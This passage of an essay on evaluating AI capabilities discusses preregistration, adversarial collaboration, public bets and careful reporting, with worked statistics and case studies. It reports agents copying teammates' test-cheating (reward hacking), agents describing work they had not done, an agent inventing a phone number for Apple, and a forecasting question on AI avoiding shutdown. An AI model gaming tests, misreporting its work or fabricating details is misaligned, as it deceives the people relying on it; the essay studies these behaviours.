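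Generous testing is expensive, and Kapoor and colleagues note that it measures something different from an ordinary benchmark. A government that wants early warning of a dangerous ability needs to know the best a model can do with plenty of money and help, while a company choosing a model for customer service needs to know how it usually performs at a price the company can afford. A failure on a small budget may be enough for the company to decide, but the government still wouldn't know whether the model could succeed with more money and help.

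If a model still fails after all this, its defenders can suggest another prompt or a larger budget. They should say which change would help and by how much, so that somebody can try it.

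## What does preregistration prevent?

An evaluator who tries several prompts, budgets and scaffolds gets several scores and must decide which to report. Preregistration removes most of that choice. Before collecting data, researchers publish their hypotheses, methods and planned analysis, usually on a website that records the date. Readers can compare the finished study with the plan.

### Ten tries at the same test

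Suppose a model's true accuracy is 50%. An evaluator tests it under ten prompt settings, with 100 fresh questions each time, and the settings make no real difference. Chance alone still spreads the scores, with a standard deviation of

√(100 × 0.5 × 0.5) = 5 questions

On average, the highest of ten independent scores is about 1.54 standard deviations above the true value, and the lowest is equally far below it:

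best of ten ≈ 50 + 1.54 × 5 ≈ 58%

worst of ten ≈ 50 − 1.54 × 5 ≈ 42%

If a model with a true accuracy of 50% is tested with ten prompts, each on a different set of 100 questions, the best score will average about 58% and the worst about 42%. An enthusiast can report the first and a sceptic the second, and both scores will be real. About one time in four, at least one of the ten scores will reach 60%. If the questions were true-or-false, a reader who saw only that score would think the model was doing better than guessing. Trying three token budgets with each prompt would produce 30 scores, and the best would average about 60%. If every setting used the same 100 questions, the scores would tend to rise and fall together, so the gap between the best and worst would usually be smaller.

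An evaluator who preregisters can name one setting in advance or promise to report the average of all ten. That average will nearly always be within about 3 points of 50%. Trying many prompts is still reasonable, because one may really be better. The evaluator can pick the best prompt on one set of questions and test it once on a new set. If the 58% was luck, the expected score on the new set is 50%.

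### Accepting a study before the results exist

Journals can also select results by rejecting studies that found nothing. *Implementing open science and reproducible research practices in mental health research* cites a finding that 98% of antidepressant trials with positive results were published, compared with 48% of those with negative results. In a registered report, researchers submit their question and methods before collecting data. If the reviewers approve, the journal agrees to publish the study whatever the results, as long as the researchers follow the plan.

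*Registered reports* (Wiseman, Watt and Kornbrot, 2019) traces an early version of preregistration to the *European Journal of Parapsychology*, where Martin Johnson introduced it in the mid-1970s. Parapsychology also helped revive interest in such safeguards. According to *Study preregistration*, a leading psychology journal published experiments by Daryl Bem that seemed to show people sensing the future. Critics blamed the results on practices such as running many analyses and selecting data, then pointed out that much of mainstream psychology used similar methods.

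### Evidence from medicine and psychology

*Likelihood of Null Effects of Large NHLBI Clinical Trials Has Increased over Time* (Kaplan and Irvin, 2015) examined 55 large trials of drugs and supplements for heart disease, all funded by a US government institute. Of the 30 trials published before 2000, 17 showed a significant benefit on their main outcome, compared with two of the 25 published from 2000 onwards. Researchers had registered all of the later trials before publication and none of the earlier ones.

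Twelve of the 25 registered trials found a benefit on a heart-related measure other than the declared main outcome. Without that declaration, the researchers could have presented many of these trials as successes, and the results after 2000 might have looked much like those from before.

But other things also changed around 2000, when registration was introduced, so this comparison can't isolate its effect. Kaplan and Irvin found that the later trials were about as likely as the earlier ones to use a placebo, so tougher comparison treatments probably don't explain the difference. They could not rule out that ordinary heart care had improved, leaving less for a new treatment to add, and they warn that their findings don't establish causation.

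Psychology has a similar gap. *An Excess of Positive Results* (Scheel, Schijen and Lakens, 2021) found that the results supported the first hypothesis in 96% of 152 ordinary papers and 44% of 71 registered reports. The 96% is hard to believe, because even if every hypothesis were true, studies with an 80% chance of detecting a true effect would support only 80% of them.

The size of the difference is less certain. *Preregistration in practice* summarises two other comparisons, which included ordinary preregistered studies as well as registered reports. One found positive results in 64% of preregistered papers and 79% of others, and the other found them in 48% and 66%. Researchers also choose whether to preregister, and may be more willing to when they doubt an idea. A negative result can also be wrong, since a study too small to detect anything will usually produce one.

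The paper that made the most direct claim for these practices was later retracted. In November 2023, Protzko and colleagues reported that 16 findings from laboratories using preregistration, large samples and open methods had a replicability of 86%. Other analyses had reported 30% to 70%, according to the news story *Scientific rigor proponents retract paper on benefits of scientific rigor*. The Center for Open Science, which promotes preregistration and whose executive director co-wrote the paper, wrote that the practices "are indeed associated with high replicability".

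The journal retracted the paper on 24 September 2024. According to its notice, the researchers had not preregistered the measures and analyses behind the main claim, although the article stated that they had. The notice also said that they had chosen some of these measures and analyses with knowledge of the data. Jessica Hullman (2024), who reviewed the paper for the journal's investigation, writes in *Well, today we find our heroes flying along smoothly…* that she searched for the preregistrations of the pilot studies and found only a handful.

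The retraction removes a piece of evidence for preregistration, but it isn't evidence that preregistration fails. It does show that the label "preregistered" gives readers little assurance until somebody compares the plan with the paper. Two critics, Bak-Coleman and Devezer, made that comparison here, and the investigation they prompted took more than seven months.

### A registered trial of AI in the laboratory

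AI researchers have begun to preregister too. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) reports a preregistered trial for which the nonprofit Active Site recruited 153 people with almost no laboratory experience. Over eight weeks in the summer of 2025, the participants used non-hazardous materials to attempt tasks that together modelled the steps of making a virus. Of these participants, 77 were randomly assigned to use leading language models as well as the web, and the other 76 could use only the web.

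Before the participants started, the researchers registered the main outcome (completing all three core tasks) and the type of statistical comparison. They registered a fuller analysis plan during the trial, while the people analysing the data still did not know who had used AI. Four of the 77 people with AI completed all three core tasks (5.2%), compared with five of the 76 without it (6.6%).

Because so few people succeeded, the researchers switched to a statistical test better suited to small numbers. After the trial ended, they also cut the yield required in the virus task to a fifth of the original, because the supplies they had provided made the original unrealistic. They reported this change, and they made it before they could find out which group it helped. A change made with that knowledge would look suspicious.

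In the cell-growing task, 68.8% of people with AI succeeded, compared with 55.3% of those without it, a difference just short of statistical significance. After seeing the results, the researchers devised an analysis that combined all the tasks, and estimated that AI raised success on a typical task by a factor of 1.4. The interval ran from 0.74 to 2.62, which includes 1, meaning no benefit.

Quantum Zeitgeist led with the cell culture result in its headline, *Llms Show 69% Cell Culture Success for Novices*. Active Site's *Does frontier AI enhance novices in molecular biology?* reported the main result first and then described "a positive trend". Preregistration did not stop Quantum Zeitgeist from choosing the more exciting number, but it lets readers see that this number was not the main result.

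Sceptics can also read too much into the trial. The researchers had planned for success rates of about 19% without AI and 40% with it. With so few successes, the trial had only about a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds. For the main outcome, the data are compatible with AI cutting the success rate by three-quarters or multiplying it by more than two and a half.

### Did people argue about it less?

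For *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*, Parry, Williams and colleagues collected predictions from 77 people before the results were known: 47 specialists in biosecurity or virology, and 30 "superforecasters", who have a record of accurate predictions. The median prediction was that 12% would succeed without AI and 27% with it. METR had collected forecasts in much the same way before its 2025 trial of programmers.

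The forecasters also estimated the risk of a major human-caused disease outbreak in 2028. Three months later, 65 of them answered again, knowing the trial's results. Twenty-six lowered their estimate, 30 kept it and nine raised it. The median fell from 0.3% to 0.2%, and the estimates moved much closer together. That is encouraging, since most of them had expected AI to help more than it did. But they had also seen one another's forecasts, which could have brought the estimates closer together without any trial.

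Eight days after the trial appeared, another study seemed to contradict it. Zhang, Knight and colleagues (2026) reported in *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* that novices with language models were 4.16 times as accurate as novices without them. These participants answered questions and wrote code on a computer, but did no lab work. *From Protocol to Pipette (2026)* treats the two results as complementary, with AI removing the intellectual obstacles to dangerous biology faster than the physical ones.

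Critics of the laboratory trial mostly accepted its numbers but objected that it tested the wrong people. They argued that a trained biologist with one gap in their knowledge is more dangerous than a novice and would benefit from AI sooner. This dispute is more useful than the one over Apple's puzzles, where people had to work out whether some of the tasks could be solved at all. Preregistration may have helped, but so may random assignment and blinded scoring. Both sides could also find support in the result, which may have made it easier to accept.

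### Seventeen experiments on AI agents

Experiments on AI agents need no laboratory or volunteers, so a researcher can preregister many in a row. *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking* (Vaid, 2026) reports 17 preregistered experiments with 20,111 agents. They test what agents tend to do rather than what they can do, but the method would suit a capability evaluation equally well.

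The agents received programming problems that each had one faulty test that no correct program could pass. They were told not to write code just to get past the tests. Of the agents that saw a teammate's cheat marked as accepted, 94% also cheated, compared with 4% of those that saw only honest work.

Before each experiment, Vaid wrote down the design, the number of agents, the main outcome, the comparisons, the analysis code and an expected range for each result. The range is valuable because it shows when a result is surprising. Later changes to a plan are dated and explained. The analysis that pools all the experiments came afterwards, and the paper labels it that way.

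The weakness is that Vaid stored the plans in the project's own repository and will release them only with the published article, so for now readers have to trust that the plans match the paper. An independent registry would have let them check. The paper came out in November 2026, which is too recent to tell whether people will dispute it less than other studies.

### What to fix before the first run

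A preregistered version of the wedding-seating test might include these entries:

| Decision | What the plan could say |
|---|---|
| Model | The exact version, and whether the evaluator will add any model released during the test |
| Prompt | The full text of one prompt, which the evaluator picks using 20 practice puzzles that do not count |
| Budget | 50,000 tokens per attempt, five attempts per puzzle, no code |
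| Exclusions | Repeat an attempt only if the server fails, and report separately how many answers hit the token limit |
| Scoring | A program accepts any seating plan that breaks no rule |
| Main result | Average success rate on the 50 puzzles with more than 25 guests |
| Evidence against each view | Below 20% counts against the claim that the model can plan such seatings, above 80% counts against the claim that it cannot, and anything between leaves the question open |

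Evaluators most often leave out the last entry. Without it, a sceptic can dismiss 85% as trial and error, and an enthusiast can call 15% a promising start. People can still say these things after reading the plan, but they will have to explain why they did not object to the thresholds earlier.

Evaluators who keep their puzzles secret can still commit to them by publishing a hash, a short code that a program computes from a file. If anyone later changes the file, its hash will no longer match the published one.

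Anyone with access to a model can run a benchmark, look at the score and then register a plan that predicts it. Large medical trials mostly avoid this problem because they can't be run quickly and in secret. An AI evaluator can prevent it by registering the plan before the model's release, or by having somebody write new puzzles after the registration date.

### Fast models, exploration and bad questions

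Many evaluators think AI moves too quickly for this. Luca Righetti, a senior author of the laboratory trial, explained the difficulty in a post for METR (2026). Companies often have only days or a few weeks between finishing a model and releasing it, while the trial took four people more than a year. Four leading models came out during the trial. Participants received new models as they appeared, but GPT-5 arrived only two weeks before the end, so nobody can infer much about it from the results.

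Most of that delay comes from recruiting people and running a laboratory, and very little from writing a plan. A team can write the plan for an automated benchmark in about a day and reuse it for every new model, which also makes the scores easier to compare. Registered reports are harder to use here because the team has to wait for reviewers before starting. Righetti suggests running large trials about twice a year to check whether the quicker benchmarks can be trusted. The laboratory trial cost $1.9 million, but most of that was a fixed cost, so adding another model would be fairly cheap.

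Vaid's experiments suggest that a fixed plan need not prevent researchers from following up surprises, though researchers also worry that it will. In the first experiment, 7% of agents working alone cheated. The surprise came in the second, where 33% of agents in teams cheated in the opening round, before they had any teammate's work to copy. The third experiment, which had its own plan, explained the surprise by testing a possible cause, a sentence telling agents that code passing the visible tests would be accepted. Thirty of 68 lone agents cheated when they had that sentence, compared with four of 68 team agents without it.

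Some evidence also suggests that registered reports are no less original than other papers. *Questionable Research Practices, Low Statistical Power, and Other Obstacles to Replicability* describes a study in which 353 researchers compared registered reports with ordinary papers on similar topics. They rated the registered reports as more rigorous and saw no difference in novelty or creativity.

A preregistered test can still address the wrong question. Apple's team could have preregistered the River Crossing puzzles with six pairs and a three-seat boat, and the models' score of zero would have been just as meaningless. In a comment on Hullman's post, the statistician Andrew Gelman wrote that preregistration can improve good science but cannot turn bad science into good. *Psychology needs to get tired of winning* argues that even if all of psychology's findings were replicable, the field could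 still fail to accumulate knowledge because nobody would have put the results together.

A published plan does at least let critics object while the evaluator can still change the test. For example, a reader could point out that the river-crossing puzzle can't be solved with six pairs.

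## Can people who disagree design a test together?

In an adversarial collaboration, people who expect different outcomes design one study together and agree beforehand on what each outcome would mean. Critics who read a preregistered plan and say nothing can still complain once the results are in, but that is harder to do when they are co-authors.

### How it works

A full adversarial collaboration has five steps:

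1. Agree on the question. Each side summarises the other's position until the other accepts the summary, and together they look for the exact claim on which they differ.
2. Write down rival predictions, including how far each possible result would change each side's mind.
3. Design a test that both sides accept as fair before anyone has seen data.
4. Name an arbiter whom both sides trust, to settle arguments over the design and sometimes to analyse the data.
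5. Publish the results jointly, whoever they favour, with separate comments where the sides still disagree.

Gary Latham, Miriam Erez and Edwin Locke used this method in a study published in 1988. Erez had found that people work harder towards goals they help to set, and Latham had found that goals set by someone else work just as well. Locke, a friend of both, arbitrated. When they compared procedures, they noticed that Latham's experimenters explained the reasons for a goal, while Erez's announced it curtly. Their joint experiments showed that this difference explained most of the conflict between their results. The study predates the work of the psychologist Daniel Kahneman, whom *Bioethics and the value of disagreement* credits with pioneering the method out of frustration with scholars who cited only the evidence that suited them.

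Kahneman's own attempt, with Barbara Mellers and Ralph Hertwig in 2001, was less conclusive. Many people judge that a woman called Linda is more likely to be a feminist bank teller than a bank teller, which is impossible because every feminist bank teller is a bank teller. Hertwig thought the error would disappear if people estimated how many women out of 100 fitted each description. With Mellers as arbiter, he and Kahneman found that the error persisted in some versions of the question but not others, and they still disagreed about what the results meant.

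### The record so far

Isch, Tetlock and Clark (2025), in *Reflections on adversarial collaboration from the adversaries*, approached 87 researchers from 18 adversarial collaborations, and 29 researchers from 13 of these projects agreed to take part. Most found the work harder than an ordinary project, and most thought the result was better. Serious conflict was rare, and 27 of the 29 would do it again, nine of them with reservations.

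About a third of respondents said they or their opponents had changed their minds, a quarter said nobody had, and the rest said it was complicated. None said the results favoured the other side, and five complained that their opponents had not changed their views enough. An arbiter of several projects had never seen anyone change their mind entirely, but said the results had not warranted it, because they tended to show that both sides had been exaggerating.

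These figures probably overstate how well the method works, because everyone who replied had finished or nearly finished a project, and participants assessed their own work. Isch and colleagues acknowledge both problems and recommend measuring people's beliefs before and after a project instead of asking them later.

The largest test so far concerned consciousness. Supporters of two theories agreed on experiments that other laboratories would run, and the results appeared in *Nature* in 2025. Global neuronal workspace theory holds that we become conscious of something when the brain broadcasts it widely, and that the front of the brain is central to this. Its supporters predicted a burst of activity there when a picture appeared and another when it vanished. Integrated information theory places consciousness mainly towards the back of the brain, and its supporters predicted that areas there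 would stay synchronised while the picture was visible. Scans and recordings from 256 people mostly did not show the second burst or the lasting synchrony. Some of each theory's predictions did hold, and neither side gave up its theory.

The quarrel started before the paper came out, when 124 researchers signed an open letter in September 2023 calling integrated information theory pseudoscience. The team had presented its first results a few months earlier. Part of the signatories' objection was that the experiments had tested predictions that particular theorists had made but that did not follow from the theory's core. The two sides had agreed on the test, but the signatories had not and were not obliged to accept it.

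A smaller project brought its two sides closer to agreement. People shown a crowd of faces overestimate the share that belong to a minority. Two groups of researchers disagreed about whether people overestimate even more when that group is also a minority where they live. *AI assists adversarial collaboration in debate on minority salience* (Mellers, Yuan and colleagues, June 2026) describes how language models listed the competing claims and drafted experiments, which the researchers then refined. The researchers varied both the ethnicity of the minority faces and the ethnicity of the participants' communities, to separate the effect of being a local minority from the effect of belonging to a particular group. Participants did overestimate more when the group was a local minority, and the two sides' confidence in the main hypotheses converged.

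Mellers and colleagues did not compare their AI-assisted adversarial collaboration with one that did not use AI, so the study shows only that language models can help with the paperwork. Tetlock and Clark also worked on the study, so some of the best evidence about adversarial collaboration comes from people who promote it.

### Twenty-two people and the end of the world

In April and May 2023, the Forecasting Research Institute tried the method on whether AI will cause an existential catastrophe by 2100, meaning human extinction or a collapse from which humanity never recovers. The institute recruited 11 worried specialists and 11 sceptics, nine of them superforecasters. Over eight weeks, the median sceptic spent 80 hours on the project and the median worried participant spent 31.

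Between the start and the end, the median worried participant's estimate of the risk fell from 25% to 20%, while the median sceptic's rose from 0.10% to 0.12%. The debate contributed little even to this small change. Of the six worried participants who lowered their estimates, three said they did so because politicians and the public had begun to pay attention to AI risk after the release of GPT-4. Each group could summarise the other's arguments well, so misunderstanding does not explain the gap.

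Participants also looked for cruxes, questions that would be settled by 2030 and whose answers would change their views most. One of the best was whether METR, then called ARC Evals, would find that an AI system could operate on its own in dangerous ways. The institute expected the answer to narrow the gap between the median pair of opponents from 22.7 percentage points to 21.5.

An invented example shows why one answer helps so little. A worried forecaster puts the risk at 20%, and would say 24% if the answer is yes and 16% if it is no. A sceptic puts it at 0.1%, and would say 1% after a yes and 0% after a no. Their gap is 19.9 points now. If the chance of a yes is 30%, halfway between the worried forecaster's 50% and the sceptic's 10%, then

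expected gap = 0.3 × (24 − 1) + 0.7 × (16 − 0) = 18.1 points

A yes would widen the gap between the two forecasters, because it would move the worried forecaster's estimate by more points than the sceptic's. Most of the gap would remain whatever the answer, since it comes from beliefs that this question does not test. In the real project, the sceptics started from the assumption that the world usually changes slowly, and the worried group started from the observation that more intelligent species have often wiped out less intelligent ones.

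The agreed wording caused trouble too. One criterion in the METR question was that an AI system could avoid being switched off. A reader pointed out that this could mean renting space from several cloud companies and starting a new copy whenever one went down, or breaking into secure private computing centres, which is far harder.

The project showed that the sceptics and the worried group disagreed much more about how soon AI might cause a catastrophe, and whether it would be extinction, than about whether AI could turn out very badly. When asked about a wider range of severe harms over the next thousand years, the sceptics gave a median probability of 30% and the worried group 40%.

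### From GPT-4 to research agents

Capability disputes ought to suit the method better, because a test of what a model can do now takes days or weeks. In the summer of 2023, Ernest Davis, a computer scientist who has often been sceptical of OpenAI's claims, ran an early test of this kind with Scott Aaronson, who was then on leave from his university to work at OpenAI. They gave GPT-4 a set of 105 new problems in mathematics and science, along with plug-ins that let it run code and use the calculation service Wolfram Alpha. The plug-ins helped a great deal, but GPT-4 often failed to put problems in a form they could use.

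Aaronson said that he and Davis saw the same glass, but that Davis looked mostly at the empty half. Their collaboration was informal, and its results are now only of historical interest, since GPT-6 Astra solved nearly all the research calculations in TheoPhysEval. But neither man could accuse the other of choosing problems that favored his own view.

CRUX, a project that sets AI agents long, messy tasks, made the most ambitious recent attempt to deal with evaluators' expectations, though it was not a full adversarial collaboration. Kapoor and colleagues describe the project's members as having a range of expectations about AI. *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues, August 2026) reports the project's test of whether agents can do AI research, which many forecasts of explosive progress assume they soon will.

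They wanted to avoid the weaknesses of two earlier kinds of test. Tasks that a program can score leave out the judgement that research requires. Human reviewers can assess AI-written papers submitted to a conference, but their decisions are erratic. When the machine-learning conference NeurIPS had two committees assess the same papers, the committees disagreed on about a quarter of the decisions. A developer can also submit many papers and announce only the one that got in.

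Kirgis and colleagues instead found two papers that researchers had submitted to NeurIPS but not yet made public. They gave an agent the main question from each, and each paper's authors reviewed what it wrote. Because the papers were not public, the agent could not look up the answers, and the reviewers had spent months on the same question. One paper, from the UK AI Security Institute, was about whether a language model's personality can be broken into traits and controlled by changing the model's weights. The other, from the University of Toronto, was about detecting when a model that makes predictions from tables becomes less accurate on new data.

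Each agent ran on Claude Opus 4.8 with a general-purpose scaffold called OpenClaw. Each agent had six days, $3,000 of model credits, computing power for experiments, and web access, and could send drafts to several AI reviewers. The CRUX team intervened to fix a software bug, extend the original five-day deadline by a day, and request a more readable rewrite.

The reviewers rejected both papers. The personality paper got a 2 and the Toronto paper a 1 on a scale from 1 to 6. In the Toronto run, the agent had tried a few ways of detecting errors from the model's internal signals, found that they failed, and concluded that no such signal could work. Viet Nguyen, who reviewed the paper, called this conclusion "a huge leap".

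The logs help explain the failures. The personality agent planned 42 hours of exploration but settled on a method after five. The Toronto agent dropped all six of its approaches within 14 hours and never looked for another. AI reviewers kept rejecting the drafts for many of the reasons human reviewers later gave, and the agents responded by adding caveats. Both agents finished with more than half of their model credits unspent. Their papers also exceeded the conference's page limit, which would have disqualified them before review.

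The engineering went much better. The agents ran hundreds of experiments, repaired broken computing environments and compiled complete papers. The literature reviews impressed both reviewers, who said the agents' first ideas resembled their own. An enthusiast could fairly cite this half of the result.

To check whether the model or scaffold was to blame, the team repeated the Toronto task with GPT-5.6 Sol in OpenAI's own scaffold, Codex. This agent found real data of the kind the first had lacked, but its experiments were still too small and it contributed nothing new. It also made the opposite budgeting mistake, spending all $3,000 in just over two days with nearly 100 hours left. The repeat makes a faulty scaffold a less likely explanation, though it covers only one of the two papers. The team could not test Anthropic's strongest model because the company had limited its abilities in this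 kind of research.

### Putting expectations on record

Before sharing any results, the team surveyed 12 collaborators about what they expected.

| Question | Prediction | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| Will the authors rate the paper a weak accept or better? | Median chance 30%, with answers from 10% or less to 95% | Both rejected |
| Will the agent answer the question in a novel, defensible way, or impress the reviewers? | Median chance 60% | Neither question answered, but some minor findings interested the reviewers |
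| Will it take shortcuts that a skilled researcher would not? | 10 of 12 said yes | Yes, by dropping ideas after small tests |
| Will it get stuck in errors it cannot fix? | 9 of 11 said yes | Only once, on the bug in OpenClaw |
| Will it select results to look better? | 7 of 11 said yes | No significant sign of it |

The survey makes it harder for anyone on the team to say afterwards that the outcome was obvious. Most had been too pessimistic about the engineering and about the agents' honesty. The collaborator who put the chance of acceptance at 95% was clearly wrong, but two rejections are weak evidence about which of the other forecasters was right. If the two decisions were independent, someone who gave each paper a 30% chance would expect both to be rejected 49% of the time, and someone who gave each 10% would expect it 81% of the time.

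Kirgis and colleagues also disclose that some of the core team are known for arguing that AI is unlikely to improve itself rapidly into a runaway superintelligence. They warn that these views could have affected how they designed their own study and read the logs, and that they may have noticed failures they expected more readily than ones they didn't. To let readers check, they released the reviews and survey answers, along with the logs and agent-written paper for the study that has since become public.

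The paper also records a disagreement among its authors. Some think the agents lacked creativity, while others blame poor reasoning or "epistemic lock-in", a failure to let go of an early conclusion.

Disclosure shows readers where bias might enter but doesn't remove it. The core team chose the questions and wrote the interpretation, and one member, Stephan Rabanser, also co-wrote the Toronto paper and reviewed agents' work. The reviewers knew that an AI had written the papers, and they had already answered the questions in their own way. One of them, David Africa, complained that the agent's paper on personality "basically misses the point of our paper", in a side comment he said he would leave out of a real review. An agent that took a good but different approach might have drawn the same complaint. Still, Africa's formal objections, such as hand-picked traits and a possibly circular measure,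 don't depend on his own approach.

The paper ends by inviting adversarial collaborations for later studies. In *AI agents can't yet do open-ended AI research*, Kapoor and Narayanan (2026) go a little further and would like adversarial collaborators on the core team. Having them there would matter more than another survey, because a collaborator who only makes a forecast has no say over which papers to use or when to stop a run.

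### Objections and later evidence

One reader of that essay objected that a better scaffold might fix the problems with tracking a budget and deciding when to abandon an idea, since both are jobs for the scaffold as much as the model. Most of the surveyed collaborators had also thought a stronger scaffold might rescue a failed run. The repeat with Codex is only partial evidence against this, because the team spent less time refining that scaffold. In November 2026, *The missing quadrant in responses to AI* (Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan, 2026) still described repeat tests with better models and scaffolds as a plan.

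A larger study by another group, *Into the Unknown* (Lee, Kim and colleagues, 2026), supports the same conclusion. The researchers asked ten scientists, most from US national laboratories, for unpublished follow-ups to their own papers and for the conditions a good follow-up must meet. Nine agents, some using newer models such as GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 5.5, wrote 15 papers each. None of the 135 papers met all the conditions.

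Here the scientists set the standard before any agent started, and the agents could read it. The CRUX reviewers used a general conference form and decided what was wrong after reading the papers. Fixed conditions make it harder for reviewers to find a new fault in a success they don't welcome. They also make scoring harsh, because a paper that misses one condition fails just like one that misses them all.

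The two studies reached different conclusions about honesty. The CRUX team found no significant cheating, while Lee and colleagues failed 114 of the 135 papers on integrity, most often for describing work the agent had not done or giving numbers its records contradicted. Their standard also covers mismatches between a paper and its code, so some of these failures may be carelessness. GPT-6 Astra graded the papers and also wrote 11 of the 21 that passed. It may be the most careful model, but an enthusiast and a sceptic designing this study together would probably have insisted on a second judge.

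Gusev and Bernal Neira (2026), in *AI Agent Swarms as Researchers*, reached nearly the opposite conclusion in September. They gave groups of agents a topic or a whole field, supplied no scientific ideas and told them to keep making useful progress. Within weeks the agents had produced notes, draft papers and proofs in five areas of optimisation and physical science. Gusev and Bernal Neira conclude that agents can already do much of the routine theoretical research in areas like these. They add that a demonstration of an ability remains valid over time, while a limit measured on one model is evidence about that model on that date.

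That is a good reason not to cite the CRUX result for years, but it doesn't make their own result stronger. They had checked only part of the output and found no major error in it, and they estimated that a full review would take months. They were also judging their own project. The two conclusions may still be compatible, since Kirgis and colleagues say their findings might not extend to incremental questions that require less creativity.

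### A test both sides could sign

The two groups could settle part of this with a joint study. The details below are invented.

| Step | What they could agree on |
|---|---|
| Question | Given only a research question, how often does an agent write a paper that specialists would accept? |
| Rival predictions | Sceptics expect at most 2 acceptances out of 20, enthusiasts at least 8 |
| Tasks | Twenty unpublished papers, half chosen by each side, with ten routine extensions and ten questions that need a new approach |
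| Agents | Each side picks a model and scaffold, with the same budget |
| Reviewers | Two specialists per question who did not write the original, reading human and AI papers without labels |
| Arbiter | Keeps the labels, approves any change and rules on failed runs |
| Publication | One set of results, a separate comment from each side, and each side's estimates from before and after |

Twenty papers would give a much clearer answer than two. An agent that succeeds on 40% of such questions would fail on both papers in a two-paper test 36% of the time, but in a 20-paper test it would have two or fewer accepted less than 1% of the time. With one agent from each side and $3,000 a run, the model credits for 20 papers would cost $120,000. The reviewers' time might be harder to get, and hiding the labels would be difficult if AI papers remained as dense as the ones in the CRUX study.

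The split between routine and new questions matters most. If agents succeeded on eight of the routine questions and none of the new ones, each side would have been right about the kind of work it had in mind.

### How a joint test can still fail

Opponents who must agree on a test may settle for one that neither cares about, because neither minds losing it. In the dispute over AI and catastrophe, even one of the best questions closed only about 5% of the gap between the two sides' estimates. If neither side expects any result to change its estimate, they should look for another test.

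People can also explain away a failed prediction. A sceptic might say that the reviewers were too lenient, and an enthusiast might say that a better model came out the next week. Written predictions, like a preregistered plan, at least show that the excuse is new. The enthusiast's excuse may be true, since models change faster than most collaborations can finish. The sides can agree in advance to rerun the same design on later models, using fresh questions.

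In some disputes, the two sides don't predict different results. Lawrence Chan and Gary Marcus agreed on most of what the models in Apple's study could do, but disagreed about whether writing a program counts as solving the puzzle. The CRUX researchers read the same logs and argued over the word "creativity". An experiment can help only if each side's description implies a different result. For example, telling the agents to start again from scratch should help if they were locked in to an early conclusion, but not much if they lacked creativity.

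The people who most need to take part may refuse. Isch and colleagues suspect that researchers who doubt their theory would survive a test are the least willing to join one. They suggest instead recruiting the leading advocates' colleagues, who have less reputation to lose. A commentator with a large audience can still reject the result, as the signers of the consciousness letter did, but will have to explain why people with similar views accepted the design.

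### Bets

A public bet is quicker to arrange. In 1998 the neuroscientist Christof Koch bet the philosopher David Chalmers a case of wine that within 25 years researchers would find a clear pattern of brain activity underlying consciousness. Koch conceded in June 2023, at the meeting where the team testing the two theories presented its first results. Those results had not refuted his general view, but they did not provide the clear answer he had bet on.

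Odds also reveal how confident people are. At the end of 2024 Marcus and Miles Brundage, a former OpenAI policy researcher, bet on whether AI would be able to do at least eight of ten difficult tasks by the end of 2027. If it can, Marcus gives $2,000 to a charity of Brundage's choice, and if it can't, Brundage gives $20,000 to one of Marcus's. Going by the money alone, Brundage should accept only if his confidence is above

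20,000 ÷ (20,000 + 2,000) ≈ 91%

The publicity may be worth more to both men than the money, so this is only a rough guide to what Brundage believed.

A bet forces people to say what would count as losing, which many commentators on AI never do. But it produces no new evidence and doesn't explain the outcome. If AI manages seven of the ten tasks, Marcus wins, although a reader might reasonably be more impressed by the seven successes than by the three failures. The wording can also cause arguments. One task is to turn mathematical proofs into a form that a computer can check. AI already does this on a large scale, and the results are fairly easy to verify. Another is to write books good enough for a Pulitzer Prize, which Marcus and Brundage will need their panel of judges to assess.

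## How should a result be reported so that it is hard to stretch?

Marcus and Brundage could agree on the wording of their bet before making it. Evaluators can't control how other people word a result, and most readers see only a sentence or two about it. But evaluators usually write the first sentence about a result, and they can make that sentence hard to quote misleadingly.

### One app, two headlines

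In April 2026, before the CRUX project tested research agents, Kapoor and colleagues reported a smaller experiment in which an agent built a simple iPhone app and got it into Apple's App Store. The agent ran on Claude Opus 4.6, with OpenClaw as its scaffold. They were less interested in the programming than in the paperwork, such as publishing a privacy policy, preparing screenshots and filling in Apple's forms.

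An agent took 45 minutes to build a breathing-exercise app and submit it to Apple, which approved it ten days later. The run cost about $1,000, of which $25 went on building and submitting the app and nearly all the rest on checking every five minutes whether Apple had replied. People stepped in five times, one of them avoidable, when the agent could not find login details they had already given it. The agent also gave Apple an invented phone number instead of asking for a real one.

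An enthusiast could accurately write "AI builds and submits an iPhone app for $25", and a sceptic could just as accurately write "AI spends $1,000 on a breathing app, loses its login and gives Apple a fake phone number". Neither figure is a good estimate of what the next app would cost. The $25 leaves out the ten days of waiting, eight hours of people's time and $50 in model costs to set up the agent. The $1,000 reflects an unusual setting that woke the agent 2,880 times in ten days. OpenClaw normally wakes an agent every half hour, which would have meant 480 checks.

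This sentence would be harder for either of them to stretch:

> In one run in early 2026, after eight hours of human set-up, an agent using Claude Opus 4.6 got a simple app into Apple's App Store with five interventions and an invented phone number. The run cost about $1,000, most of it spent on checking for Apple's reply.

The researchers' own summaries are easier to stretch. Their essay opens with the claim that the agent made "just two errors" (the lost login details and the phone number), but it later mentions a sound switch that does nothing and a screenshot with visible formatting errors. The abstract of the later paper by Kapoor and colleagues mentions the avoidable intervention but not the phone number. Someone who read only the abstract could repeat it in good faith and make the agent look more dependable than it was.

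### What to include

The model and the test date matter because people can keep quoting a result after the model tested is out of date. For example, they can repeat "AI fails at diagnosis" for years after a test of one cheap model. *Frontier Lag* (Gringras and Salahshoor, 2026) audited 18,574 papers that tested language models. Only 18.4% of the full texts stated when the tests took place. It estimated that 52.5% of the abstracts drew conclusions about "AI" in general instead of the models tested.

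Missing dates also made the audit less certain. The median paper tested models 10.45 points behind the best available on a capability index. For comparison, Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Claude Opus 4.5 are 7.9 points apart. But the researchers had to estimate most test dates. Among the 746 papers that gave a date and tested a model on the index, the median gap was only 3.52 points. Gringras and Salahshoor also warn that a result from an older model isn't necessarily wrong about newer ones, since nobody has repeated these tests.

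A report should also describe the test conditions. The CRUX team told the agent that it was being evaluated and that unnecessary requests for help would count against it. They suspect this encouraged it to invent the phone number. A reader who doesn't know about the instruction might assume the agent would do the same in ordinary use.

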